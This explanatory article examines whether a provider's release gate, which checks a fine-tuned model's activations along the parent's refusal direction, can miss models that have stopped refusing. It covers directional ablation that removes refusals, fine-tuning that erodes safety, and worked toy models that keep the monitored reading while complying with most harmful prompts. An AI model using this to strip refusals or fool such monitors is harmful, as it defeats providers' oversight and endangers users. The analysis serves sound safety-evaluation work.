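# Whether fine-tuning can remove refusals while the monitored refusal direction stays unchanged

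## The refusal direction and a fine-tuning gate built on it

Companies train their chat models to refuse some requests, such as requests for malware. A refusal direction is a direction in a language model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. In 2024, researchers reported that refusal depended on a single such direction in each of the 13 open chat models they examined. Erasing the direction largely stopped the models from refusing, and adding it made one model refuse a harmless request to list the health benefits of yoga.

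The finding suggests a safety check. Several providers let customers fine-tune a model (train it further on their own data), and the fine-tuned model may refuse less than its parent. To check for this before release, the provider can send the fine-tuned model harmful requests and grade the answers, but this is slow and depends on the choice of requests. It can instead run harmful prompts through the model without generating answers and measure how strongly the prompts still register along the parent's refusal direction. A fixed-direction gate is a release check that relies on this measurement and blocks a model whose reading has moved too far.

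### Layers, activations and the residual stream

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that runs to a few thousand entries in a mid-sized model. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (32 of them in Llama-3 8B, an open model from Meta). Each layer does two things to a token's vector x. An attention component adds information from the earlier tokens, and a small network called an MLP then adds the result of a further computation:

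x̃ = x + attention(x and the tokens before it)

next x = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

Both steps add to the vector, so it is a running total to which every layer contributes. Researchers call this total the residual stream, and its value at one layer for one token is an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the activation at the final token into probabilities for the next token, which is the first token of the answer.

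Whatever an early layer adds to the total stays there for later layers to use, unless one of them cancels it. A widely held hypothesis is that models represent each concept as a direction in the vector space. To measure how much of a direction an activation x contains, one scales the direction to a vector r of length one and takes the dot product r · x, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. The resulting number is called the projection. For r = (1, 0, 0), it is the first entry of x.

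### Finding the direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found the direction by subtraction. They ran a chat model on 128 harmful instructions and 128 harmless ones, recorded the activations, averaged each group and took the difference:

d = h − b

Here h is the mean activation on harmful prompts and b is the mean on harmless ones. This technique is called difference in means. The length of d is the distance between the two means, and dividing d by its length gives the refusal direction r.

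Doing this subtraction at every layer and at several token positions produces many candidate directions. Arditi and colleagues used only the tokens between the user's instruction and the model's answer, which are chat-format markers that are the same for every prompt. They tested each candidate on 32 further prompts of each type and kept the one whose removal suppressed refusals most, subject to three conditions. The direction had to cause refusals when added to harmless prompts, its removal had to leave the model's output on harmless prompts nearly unchanged, and it had to come from the first 80% of the layers, because a direction from the last layers might encode only the opening word of a refusal.

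The best layer and token position for reading refusal differed considerably between models. In Llama-3 8B, it was layer 12 of 32, at the fifth token from the end. In Qwen 72B, it was layer 62 of 80, at the last token. A provider therefore has to find the right layer and position for its own parent model.

### What the direction did in 13 models

A difference between two averages need not cause anything. To find out whether this one did, the team intervened on it in two ways. Directional ablation removes the component along r from an activation:

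x′ = x − (r · x) r

They did this at every layer and token, which kept the projection at zero. Activation addition instead adds the unscaled difference d to the activations at the layer d came from.

The 13 models came from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3) and ranged from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Without intervention, they refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set. Ablating the direction made them refuse far less often and give unsafe answers instead, while adding it made them refuse harmless instructions. Ablation lowered scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning by less than 1% on average. The consistent exception was TruthfulQA, which has many questions about conspiracy theories and stereotypes.

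The best argument for a gate is that the refusal direction helps cause refusals as well as correlating with them, at least in these models. A smaller experiment in the same paper supports this. The team took one nonsense string that makes Qwen 1.8B comply when a user appends it to a harmful request, and found that it lowered activations along the refusal direction to about the level of harmless prompts. A random string of the same length did not. The team acknowledges that they tested only one model and one string.

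Other results in the paper should make a provider more cautious, because they show that a model can have a projection of zero and still comply with few harmful requests. The team also wrote the ablation permanently into the weights, which is mathematically equivalent, and tested the altered models on a second set of harmful requests. With its projection at exactly zero, Llama-2 70B complied with 62.9% of them without a system prompt (the standing instruction that precedes a conversation), but with only 4.4% under its default system prompt, which contains lengthy instructions to be safe.

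Base models are a more awkward case for the gate because they do not refuse, yet they can still give a strong reading on the refusal direction. A base model is the raw text predictor from which a company makes a chat model. Arditi and colleagues compared four chat models with their base models and found that harmful prompts aligned with the chat model's refusal direction about as strongly in the base model as in the chat model. They infer that safety training repurposes an existing direction rather than building one from scratch. They also acknowledge that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal. This result is not yet a false pass, meaning a fine-tuned model that the gate accepts although it complies with harmful requests, because the base model is not a fine-tuned version of the chat model.

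The paper includes one direct comparison with ordinary fine-tuning, on Llama-3 8B. The refusal score is the share of answers to harmful requests that contain a stock refusal phrase, and the safety score is the share that a separate classifier judged safe.

| Llama-3 8B Instruct | Refusal score | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Directional ablation | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| Fine-tuning on harmful examples | 0.00 | 0.08 |

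Fine-tuning removed refusals at least as thoroughly as ablation did, although it did not target the refusal direction. The comparison covers refusals, safety and the model's fit to ordinary text, but not the fine-tuned model's projections onto the direction, which a gate would need.

### Why a provider wants a check

Researchers have known since at least 2024 that fine-tuning can remove refusals. *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, reported that fine-tuning on ten harmful examples was enough to make OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-Chat answer most harmful prompts. Fine-tuning on popular datasets with no harmful content also weakened refusals, though less.

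Harmless training data is more troublesome for a provider than harmful data, because screening the customer's data will not catch it. *DataShield* (2026) and *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) both start from the observation that harmless data can still degrade a model's safety, and try to find the samples responsible. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) covers three models that take speech as input. Fine-tuning them on harmless recordings raised the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals) from single digits to as much as 87.12%, though the experimenters had filtered the recordings for closeness to harmful content.

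A provider therefore has to examine the fine-tuned model itself, and there is decent evidence that the refusal direction is a sensible thing to check. In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Amiri (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1 8B on a handful of harmful examples and compared its activations during training with a small set of refusal directions from the parent model, rather than just one. The activations on harmful prompts moved steadily away from those directions as harmful compliance, the share of harmful requests that the model answers, went up. The gate would work if every fine-tuned model behaved this way.

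### The gate, step by step

The procedure has a part that the provider carries out once and a part that it repeats for every customer.

1. The provider chooses a fixed set of harmful prompts and a fixed set of harmless ones, and puts both into the model's chat format.
2. It runs them through the parent, extracts the refusal direction r, and settles on one layer and one token position.
3. It records the parent's own score, for instance the average projection of the harmful prompts on r.
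4. When a customer's fine-tuning job ends, it runs the same prompts through the fine-tuned model and records the activations at the same layer and position.
5. It projects them on the parent's r. It does not extract a new direction.
6. It compares the score with the parent's. Inside a set tolerance the fine-tuned model goes into service, and outside it the provider blocks the model or sends it for closer testing.

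A tighter tolerance causes more false alarms, in which the gate blocks a model that still behaves safely, while a looser one causes more false passes.

*RAS* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method close to this design. The method extracts refusal directions from a run of consecutive layers in a safety-trained reference model and freezes them. It then gives each related model 11 direct harmful requests and 11 jailbreak versions, and averages the alignment of the last input token with the frozen directions. It converts the drop from the reference into a score from 0 to 100, using a scale calibrated on models whose behaviour had already been tested. Across 18 further variants of Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, the score correlated at 0.934 with the share of harmful requests that did not succeed.

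That is a high correlation, and once the calibration data were available, scoring five models was 3 to 80 times faster than generating and judging their answers. But a correlation describes the trend across models, and a gate is used to decide on each model individually, including one whose owner wants it to pass. Huang and colleagues propose using the score to screen models and decide which to audit first, and they warn against reading it as a probability of safety. Every reference model gets the same score, however safe it is. A gate of this type has the same property because it measures departure from the parent and assumes the parent is safe.

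Fixing the layer and token position at which the gate measures the refusal direction is also risky. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) reports that fine-tuning can shift both the layer and the position at which an extraction finds the direction. The parent model's direction can still be effective after fine-tuning. In a Llama-2 7B model fine-tuned on medical data, the same paper built the parent's direction into the weights at the layer where the fine-tuned model's own direction was found, and the success rate of an automated attack fell from 31% to 4%. A gate that reads the parent's layer might therefore measure a direction that still works, but at the wrong layer.

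In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) fitted probes, small classifiers that detect some property from activations, on two parent models and applied them unchanged after routine updates. Fine-tuning often harmed the probes a lot, while compressing the model's numbers did little harm. The effect also varied greatly by property. Probes for private information lost substantial accuracy in 57.1% of all cases, compared with only 7.9% for probes of what Duan calls refusal-compliance.

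The low figure is somewhat encouraging for the gate. However, the refusal-compliance probes distinguished truly unsafe prompts from safe ones that resemble them, using labels that described the prompts rather than the updated model's answers. A probe can therefore keep classifying prompts correctly after the model has begun to comply with the unsafe ones.

### Four readings that are easy to confuse

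Papers report several different quantities as the strength or stability of the refusal direction, and a result about one need not hold for another. Asif and Amiri distinguish anchored measurements, which measure a fine-tuned model's activations against the parent's geometry, from comparative measurements, which extract the geometry again after fine-tuning and compare it with the parent's. In the formulas below, r is the parent's refusal direction scaled to length one, and h(M) and b(M) are the mean activations of a model M on harmful and harmless prompts.

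The mean projection is the plainest anchored reading:

p(M) = r · h(M)

It uses the harmful prompts alone. Anything that shifts all activations along r, harmless ones included, will change it.

The harmful-harmless gap removes that problem by subtraction:

g(M) = r · (h(M) − b(M))

In *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?*, Hurtado (2026) averages this gap over a band of middle layers and divides it by the parent's gap. The ratio is near 1 for an intact model and falls towards 0 as the model loses refusal along r. Dividing by the parent's gap also makes models of different numerical scale comparable.

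The cosine between directions is a comparative reading. One repeats the difference in means on the fine-tuned model, scales the result to length one, calls it r′, and computes

c = r · r′

A value of 1 means that the direction has not turned, and 0 means that the new direction is at right angles to the old. Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, tracked this cosine while they trained three models on ordinary reasoning and dialogue data. It declined in all three, fastest in the first round of training, and strongly in the layers near the output. They suspect that the drift is one cause of the lost refusals. (The alignment that Huang and colleagues average is also a cosine, but between an activation and the parent's direction, and it is an anchored reading.)

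Separation in pooled standard deviations measures how cleanly the two groups of prompts come apart:

s(M) = (m₁ − m₀) / σ

Here m₁ and m₀ are the mean projections of the harmful and harmless prompts, and σ is their pooled standard deviation, usually the square root of the average of the two groups' variances. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) uses this quantity to scan models, projecting onto the scanned model's own direction at the layer that best separates the two groups. A large value therefore means that the model distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones along some direction, which may or may not be the parent's. When a trusted baseline exists, Messenger also compares the model with it, requiring a cosine above 0.8 and a separation within 20% of the stored value.

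The simplest fixed-direction gate uses the mean projection or the gap. The other two readings require a new extraction from each fine-tuned model, but a provider could add them with little extra work.

### A worked example

Suppose activations had three entries instead of thousands. The parent's mean activation is (4, 1, 0) on harmful prompts and (0, 1, 0) on harmless ones. The difference is (4, 0, 0), since the second entry is 1 in both means and cancels. Dividing the difference by its length, 4, gives the refusal direction, (1, 0, 0). The mean projection onto this direction is 4 for harmful prompts and 0 for harmless ones, so the gap is 4. If the projections within each group have a standard deviation of 1, the separation is also 4.

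All the parent's readings except the cosine are thus the same number, which illustrates how people confuse them. The readings differ once the model changes. The table shows what happens when one thing about the parent is changed at a time.

| Model | Mean projection | Gap | Cosine with parent's direction | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Both means move by 1 along r | 5 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
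| Harmful mean shrinks to (2, 1, 0) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Spread within each group doubles | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

When both means move together, a gate on the mean projection would block the model even though harmful and harmless prompts are as far apart as before. When the harmful mean shrinks, the gap halves, but the cosine does not change because it does not depend on length. When the spread doubles, some harmful prompts lie much closer to the harmless group than before, but the means do not change and only the separation falls.

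If the gate has a tolerance of 10% on the gap, it accepts any fine-tuned model whose gap is between 3.6 and 4.4. Suppose that after training, a customer's model has a mean of 3.9 in the first entry on harmful prompts and 0 on harmless ones. Its gap is 3.9, a loss of 2.5%, so it passes. The provider now knows that harmful prompts still lie, on average, almost as far along the parent's direction as they did before. But it hasn't read any of the model's answers, so it doesn't yet know whether a model can pass this way and still comply with harmful requests.

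## Why an unchanged projection does not guarantee unchanged refusals

A provider that accepts a fine-tuned model because its projection has barely changed assumes that the refusal direction causes refusals in the parent model and that the fine-tuned model still uses the direction in the same way. If both are true, a stable projection means that the model's refusals are also unchanged.

Arditi and colleagues changed the projection in 13 parent models by ablating or adding the refusal direction, and held the rest of each model fixed. Their results are good evidence that the projection affects refusal in those models. But fine-tuning can change weights in every layer at once, and the experiments don't show how a model uses the direction after that.

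The evidence that the direction causes refusals is also stronger for some parent models than for others. When choosing a direction, the team estimated the chance of a refusal from the first token of the answer by adding up the probabilities of tokens that typically open a refusal, such as the "I" of "I cannot". They converted the sum p into log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which are above zero when a refusal is more likely than not. After they added the direction to harmless prompts, the average log-odds were 7.7 in Llama-3 8B but only 0.1 in Llama-3 70B, close to even odds.

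An unchanged projection guarantees unchanged refusals only if the later layers still convert a given projection into refusals at the same rate as before fine-tuning, and nothing else that affects refusals has changed. Fine-tuning can break either condition without changing the projection.

### Two models that pass the gate

The three-entry example needs a rule for what the later layers do with an activation. Suppose that the parent's later layers compute a refusal score from the activation (a, b, c) and that a logistic function turns the score into a probability:

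score = 1.5a + b − 4

probability of refusal = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

The score is the log-odds of a refusal, and a is the projection onto the refusal direction, (1, 0, 0). For simplicity, every prompt lies at the mean of its group. Harmful prompts are at (4, 1, 0) and score 3, so the parent model refuses 95% of them. Harmless prompts are at (0, 1, 0) and score −3, so it refuses 5% of them.

This parent passes both causal tests. Ablating the direction sets a to 0, which lowers the score of harmful prompts to −3 and the refusal rate to 5%. Adding (4, 0, 0) to harmless prompts raises their score to 3 and the refusal rate to 95%.

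If the continuity premise holds, the gate also works well. The customer's model, with a projection of 3.9, would score 2.85 on harmful prompts and still refuse about 95% of them. A model with a projection of 3.6, at the lower edge of the 10% tolerance, would refuse 92%.

The premise fails for two example fine-tuned models. Model A's activations exactly match the parent's at the layer the gate measures, but its later layers weight *a* by 0.25 instead of 1.5. Harmful prompts score 0.25 × 4 + 1 − 4 = −2, and the model refuses only 12% of them.

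Model B has the parent's later layers. On harmful prompts, a is still 4, but b has fallen from 1 to −4. The score is therefore 1.5 × 4 − 4 − 4 = −2, and the model again refuses 12% of these prompts. Both models are false passes, since they comply with 88% of harmful prompts, compared with 5% for the parent.

| | Parent | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean activation on harmful prompts | (4, 1, 0) | (4, 1, 0) | (4, −4, 0) |
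| Weight of a in the later layers | 1.5 | 0.25 | 1.5 |
| Mean projection of harmful prompts | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Harmful-harmless gap | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Harmful prompts refused | 95% | 12% | 12% |
| Cosine of a new direction with the parent's | 1 | 1 | 0.62 |
| Harmless prompts refused after adding (4, 0, 0) | 95% | 12% | 95% |

Extracting the direction again from model B gives the difference between its two means, (4, −4, 0) − (0, 1, 0) = (4, −5, 0). This vector has a length of about 6.4, so its cosine with the parent's direction is 4 / 6.4, or about 0.62. That is below Messenger's threshold of 0.8, so extracting the direction again would detect the change.

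Model A passes the cosine check with a value of 1. Its activations at that layer are identical to the parent's, so no measurement of them could distinguish the two models. Repeating the addition test on the fine-tuned model would detect the change in A, because adding the direction no longer makes it refuse harmless prompts, but B would pass that test.

Re-extracting the refusal direction can also be unreliable. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025), which describes the safety-training method DeepRefusal, reports that updating the direction during fine-tuning gave "very unstable" results. It was difficult to get directions that both caused refusals when added and prevented them when removed. A low cosine might therefore reflect a poor extraction rather than a change like model B's.

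### One number out of thousands

Model B is possible because the parent's later layers use b, even though the refusal direction has no component along it. That component is zero because b is the same for harmful and harmless prompts in the parent, however much weight the later layers give b. Ablating or adding the refusal direction doesn't change b, so these interventions don't reveal its role either.

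In a real model such as Llama-2 7B, an activation has 4,096 entries, and the projection reduces them to a single number. Activations with the same projection can therefore differ in 4,095 independent directions, and the gate gives the same result for all of them. Most of those directions may have nothing to do with refusal, but a provider can't use the projection to check this.

Some evidence suggests that refusal depends on more than the difference between harmful and harmless prompts. Llama-2 70B still refused most harmful requests under its default system prompt when its projection was held at zero. *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models* (2024) examined the activations of eight models with and without safety prompts, which are standing instructions to behave safely. The activations for harmful and harmless questions were largely separable without any safety prompt, and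 different safety prompts moved them in similar directions.

Arditi and colleagues cite that work as an argument that models represent harmfulness and refusal differently. If so, a safety prompt may act partly through something like b. But the evidence is fairly rough, because the plots reduce each activation to two dimensions.

### One layer

A gate that reads one layer measures only the computation up to that layer, so it can't detect changes in later layers, such as Model A's. In Llama-2 70B, Arditi and colleagues selected the direction at layer 21 of 80, which leaves 59 layers unmeasured. Their search excluded the last fifth of the network, so a gate at the selected layer always leaves at least that fifth unmeasured.

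Du and colleagues found that the refusal direction generally drifted more in the deeper layers of their two Llama models, so a gate at an early layer would have measured it where it had changed least. In Qwen2, the drift was larger in the middle layers.

The best layer for finding the refusal direction can also change after fine-tuning. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues repeated the search on five publicly available fine-tuned models and compared the results with those from the parent models (*Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*). The last column shows how many of 100 plainly worded harmful requests each fine-tuned model answered.

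| Parent | Training domain | Layer, before and after | Token position, before and after | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | Medicine | 14, 13 | last, fifth from end | 0% |
| Llama-2 7B | Law | 14, 12 | last, second from end | 0% |
| Llama-2 7B | Finance | 14, 12 | last, fifth from end | 0% |
| Gemma-2 9B | Medicine | 31, 21 | last, last | 1% |
| Gemma-2 9B | Finance | 31, 31 | last, fifth from end | 21% |

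The refusal direction's layer, token position or both changed in every model, but the size of the change was a poor predictor of how often a model answered the requests. The medical Gemma model, whose direction moved by ten layers, answered 1% of them, while the financial Gemma model, whose direction stayed at the same layer, answered 21%. The three Llama models still refused every request.

It is also unclear how much the layer matters. When Chhabra and colleagues built the parent's direction into the medical Llama model at the new layer, it stopped most attacks that used optimised nonsense strings. When they built it in at the parent's layer, 20% of those attacks still succeeded. This suggests a gate should follow the direction to its new layer. However, on an attack that manipulates how the model samples its answers, the two layers gave almost the same result, 10.8% and 11.6%.

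Some of the movement in the selected layer may come from the search itself. The search picks the highest-scoring candidate, so if two neighbouring layers score almost equally, a trivial change to the model can swap them. *COSMIC* (2025), which presents another way of selecting refusal directions, lists the chosen layer and position for each technique as well as each model. When only the conditions of the selection step were changed, its method found the same location in 10 of 12 cases. A shift from layer 14 to 13 is therefore weak evidence of a real change, though a shift from 31 to 21 is harder to dismiss.

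### One token position

What the gate measures depends on the token at which it reads the activation. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared the last token of the user's instruction with the last token of the whole prompt, after the chat-format markers, in three chat models.

One study looked at cases where models answered harmful instructions or refused harmless ones. When a model answered a harmful instruction, its activations at the end of the instruction mostly resembled those for other harmful instructions. At the end of the prompt, they resembled those for harmless instructions that the model answered. Activations at the end of the instruction thus mainly reflect whether the request is harmful, while those at the end of the prompt mainly reflect whether the model will refuse.

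Another experiment supports distinguishing the refusal direction from the direction taken at the end of the instruction. Zhao and colleagues gave Qwen2 7B harmless instructions and asked it to answer "Certainly" if the instruction could cause harm and "No" otherwise. Pushing the activations along the end-of-instruction direction changed the answer to "Certainly". Pushing them along the refusal direction generally left it at "No", even though this had made the model refuse when the question was absent. In Llama-2 7B, the two directions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

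A gate that reads the wrong position could show that harmful prompts still register as harmful but miss a change in refusals. Zhao and colleagues found fine-tuned models that had begun to comply with harmful prompts even though their harmfulness reading was almost unchanged.

It isn't always obvious whether a gate would measure harmfulness or refusal. For Llama-3 8B, Arditi and colleagues selected the first chat-format marker after the instruction, right next to the token at which Zhao and colleagues measured harmfulness. The choice of layer matters too. *HARC* (2026) reports that the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama-3.1 8B diverge most in the late layers.

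Both positions also come before the answer. In one example from Arditi and colleagues, an altered Qwen 72B opened with a stock refusal and then provided the harmful content anyway. A measurement at the end of the prompt may therefore match the opening words but poorly predict the rest of the response. *HARC* extends the measurement to tokens in the response because its developers suspected that a model may still detect harm while it writes an answer, even if the prompt got past its refusals.

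### A fixed set of prompts and their average

The provider's prompts are a sample, usually of clear cases. Arditi and colleagues drew their harmless prompts from a set of everyday tasks, such as writing a Memorial Day speech. For validation, they dropped harmful prompts that the model was unlikely to refuse and harmless ones that it was likely to refuse. Using clear cases makes the direction easier to find, but the projection measured on them is weak evidence of how the model handles borderline requests.

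The format of a request also matters. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) used questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity in both open-ended and multiple-choice form. In Llama-3.1 8B, open-ended questions that the model refused aligned more strongly with the refusal direction than multiple-choice questions did. Removing the direction lowered the estimated probability of refusal on open-ended questions that the model had mostly refused, but hardly changed the probability of the correct letter on multiple-choice questions.

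Qwen3 8B showed the same ordering, but the differences were close to zero and based on few refused questions. At least in the Llama model, a reading from one format cannot reliably replace a reading from the other.

Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions varied more between categories of risk than refusal directions did. A gate that actually measures refusal may therefore need less varied topics than one that measures harmfulness.

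Averaging can also hide a loss of refusals within the provider's own prompts. Suppose a fine-tuned model keeps the parent's later layers and its value of b, but 90 of 100 harmful prompts now have a projection of 4.4 and the other ten have 0.4. The mean is still (90 × 4.4 + 10 × 0.4) / 100 = 4, but the model refuses 97% of the 90 prompts and only 8% of the ten. If those ten are all about malware, the model now complies with most malware requests and refuses other harmful requests slightly more often than before.

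### What training usually does

These examples show only that such failures are possible. They don't show that training usually produces them, or that the gate is useless.

Ordinary training has no loss term that holds the projection at 4 while refusals disappear, so an exact match like model A's or B's would be something of a coincidence.

Evidence from real models partly supports the reply. In the experiments by Asif and Amiri and by Huang and colleagues, readings on the parent's directions tracked behaviour. Chhabra and colleagues compared the medical Llama model with its parent on 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts. In the fine-tuned model, the harmful prompts were harder to separate from the harmless ones along the parent's direction, the fine-tuned model's own direction, and a third direction that the team computed from half of the prompts and tested on the rest.

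They traced almost all of the weakened refusal signal to layers before the one they examined, where a gate can detect a change. Yet the model refused every plainly worded harmful request, so blocking the model might have been a false alarm for those requests, although 31% of the attacks with optimised strings succeeded.

Ordinary training has no term that makes the projection fall when refusals do. It rewards the model for producing the customer's answers, and changes either before or after the gate's layer can produce them. Arditi and colleagues cite early evidence that fine-tuning leaves the relevant internal circuitry largely unaltered, which seems to favour the continuity premise. But in one of the studies they cite, researchers fine-tuned a model to be less toxic and could then undo the change by scaling a small number of MLP weights. Most of a mechanism can therefore survive fine-tuning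 while a few weights determine how much effect it has, much as in model A.

The gate can still be useful without offering a guarantee. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 fine-tuned models have lost their refusals, and that the gate accepts 10 of those along with 810 of the 900 safe ones. Only 1.2% of the accepted models are then unsafe, compared with 10% of the original 1,000. If the gate accepted 50 of the unsafe models instead, the share would be 5.8%, and if it accepted 90, the share would be 10%, the same as without the gate. The gate's usefulness therefore depends on how often models that have lost their refusals keep the same reading, which only measurements on real fine-tuned models can establish.

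## How many directions carry refusal

Model B lost its refusals through a component of the activation that the gate does not read. If only one direction affects refusal in a real model, the gate can measure that direction, at least up to the layer it reads. If several do, fine-tuning could weaken refusals through one of them while the gate's reading on another stays the same.

Arditi and colleagues showed that one direction per model matters, but their experiments were not a search for others.

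### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for refusal directions by optimisation instead of subtraction. They started from random vectors and adjusted each one so that adding more of it would make refusals steadily more likely, and ablating it would make the model answer harmful prompts while behaving normally on harmless ones. They used seven chat models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3 families, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters.

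The same search can look for a whole region of directions. A concept cone contains every direction that one can make by mixing N basis directions in amounts that are never negative:

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ ≥ 0 and at least one above 0

The basis directions b₁ to b_N are at right angles to one another. With N = 1 the cone is a single direction, and with N = 2 it is a quarter of a plane. The cone excludes negative amounts of the basis directions because the opposite of a refusal direction would suppress refusals. Every direction in the cone, including the mixtures, should meet the two requirements.

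The team found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models. To test a cone, they drew 256 directions from it at random and measured the effect of ablating each. In cones with more dimensions, more of these directions had little effect, and this began at fewer dimensions in the smaller Qwen models. In Gemma 2 2B, adding dimensions beyond four did not help. Five is therefore the largest size at which the search still had some success.

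Finding several directions that each reduce refusals when ablated also doesn't prove that a model has several refusal mechanisms. In the three-entry example, the parent's later layers compute a single refusal score, 1.5a + b − 4. Ablating (1, 0, 0) cuts refusals of harmful prompts from 95% to 5%, and ablating the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71, 0) cuts them to 4%. Both ablations work by lowering that score.

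### What "independent" means

If two directions are at right angles, ablating one leaves the projection on the other unchanged at that point in the network, but that projection may still change in later layers because they compute with the altered activation. In Gemma 2 2B, Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction at right angles to the difference-in-means direction, yet ablating either one weakened the other in later layers.

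They therefore defined a stricter property, representational independence. Directions λ and μ have it if, at every layer considered,

cos(x, λ) = cos(x₋μ, λ) and cos(x, μ) = cos(x₋λ, μ)

Here x is the normal activation, and x₋μ is the activation at the same layer with μ ablated throughout the network. The search enforces the equalities only approximately, on harmful prompts and over the first 90% of the layers.

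Several directions met this standard, each independent of the difference-in-means direction and of those found before it. The directions found later were weaker. Wollschläger and colleagues report a success rate of about 36% for ablating the first. In Gemma 2 2B, the model they used for most of these tests, harmful compliance was 2.5% without intervention and 78.6% after they ablated the difference-in-means direction. Ablating four or more independent directions together worked better than ablating the difference-in-means direction alone. Ablating several difference-in-means directions from different layers did not, which suggests that the independent directions act on different parts of the process.

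Ablating an independent direction lowers refusals but hardly changes the reading on the ordinary one, so a fixed-direction gate could miss the drop. Reading the ordinary direction at more layers wouldn't help much, since the independence holds across most of the network.

But ablation intervenes on a running model, and fine-tuning on a customer's data may never produce the same change. The search was also designed to find such directions, and its results varied so much between runs that the team trained five candidates each time and kept the best. There is some evidence that the first independent direction is more than a product of the search, because ordinary input can affect the model's activation along it. Text appended to harmful prompts could greatly reduce that activation.

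### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests for reasons other than harm. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compares 11 categories of refusal. Some concern harmful or sensitive requests, such as hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. Others concern requests that lack information, exceed the model's abilities, or treat it as a person. For each category, the team computed the difference in means between 32 prompts that should be declined and 32 harmless ones.

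In Gemma-2 9B, directions from two categories typically had a cosine between 0.4 and 0.6, and a few pairs were almost at right angles. Sampling noise can't explain this, because directions from different samples of one category had an average cosine of at least 0.97.

Zhao and colleagues found very similar refusal directions across categories of risk, but they compared only harmful categories, which mostly explains the apparent conflict with this result. In Qwen2 7B, for example, the refusal direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine of 0.89 with those of the other categories. In Joad and colleagues' results, the directions for crime and hate speech have a cosine of 0.92, while those for crime and incomplete requests have a cosine of only 0.40. A gate meant to protect refusals of harmful requests needs to cover fewer directions than the full set of 11 suggests.

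Joad and colleagues then pushed each model's activations along each direction. In almost every case, the models then refused more harmful prompts, and more harmless ones with them. The exception was Qwen 7B, which still refused only about half of each group when the team used the direction for incomplete requests. The main comparison is weak evidence that the directions are equivalent, because the push was so strong that Gemma refused at least 92% of both groups whichever direction the team used. The results at lower strengths are more informative:

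| Direction in Gemma-2 9B | Strength | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with crimes | 30 | 98% | 66% |
| Treating the model as a person | 60 | 100% | 66% |
| Safety concerns | 30 | 99% | 56% |
| Incomplete requests | 60 | 94% | 47% |

The directions for non-safety refusals needed about twice the strength, but they gave much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. These figures are only a rough guide, because Gemma refused 20% to 29% of the harmless prompts at the weakest setting, even though the team had chosen the prompts so that the unsteered model would refuse half of them.

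The directions influenced how a model refused more than whether it refused. When asked how to steal money from an old lady, a model steered along the "treating the model as a person" direction replied that it was an AI and incapable of theft. When steered along the "incomplete requests" direction, it said it didn't understand.

The directions differed much more clearly under ablation than under steering. In Gemma, removing any one category's direction stopped at most 14.1% of the refusals in a pooled test set, while removing the best direction from a broader selection of prompts stopped 81.1%. In the paper's main text, that figure comes from a sample taken evenly from all 11 categories, but in its detailed results it comes from the best of five samples of short questions that the model had clearly refused. Directions from the even samples stopped an average of 45.8%.

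The choice of prompts made a large difference. Ablating one direction from WildGuardMix, a public safety dataset, stopped 1.8% of Gemma's refusals, while ablating a direction from another selection of prompts in the same dataset stopped 75.8%. A provider therefore has to run the ablation test on the direction it plans to monitor, because a reasonable set of harmful prompts may not yield a direction that affects refusal.

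Even a direction that passes the test may cover only some refusals. When Joad and colleagues removed a safety direction that worked well, Gemma refused at most 15% of prompts in each safety category but still refused 34% to 45% in each of the other categories.

### Why different directions can steer alike

Steering along many directions can give the same trade-off because each direction shifts every prompt's refusal score by the same amount. Suppose the later layers compute the score as w · x plus a constant, where x is the activation and w is a vector of weights. Adding a vector v to every activation changes every score by w · v. Two vectors with the same w · v therefore produce the same refusal rates on harmful and harmless prompts.

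In the three-entry example, w is (1.5, 1, 0), so adding 2 to a raises all scores by 3, as does adding 3 to b. The two directions are at right angles, but both changes give the same trade-off, raising refusals of harmful prompts from 95% to 99.8% and refusals of harmless prompts from 5% to 50%.

Ablation removes only what an activation already contains. Setting a to 0 lowers the score of harmful prompts by 6 points, because a was 4. Setting b to 0 lowers it by only 1 point, and the model still refuses 88% of those prompts. So two directions can have the same effect under steering but quite different effects under ablation.

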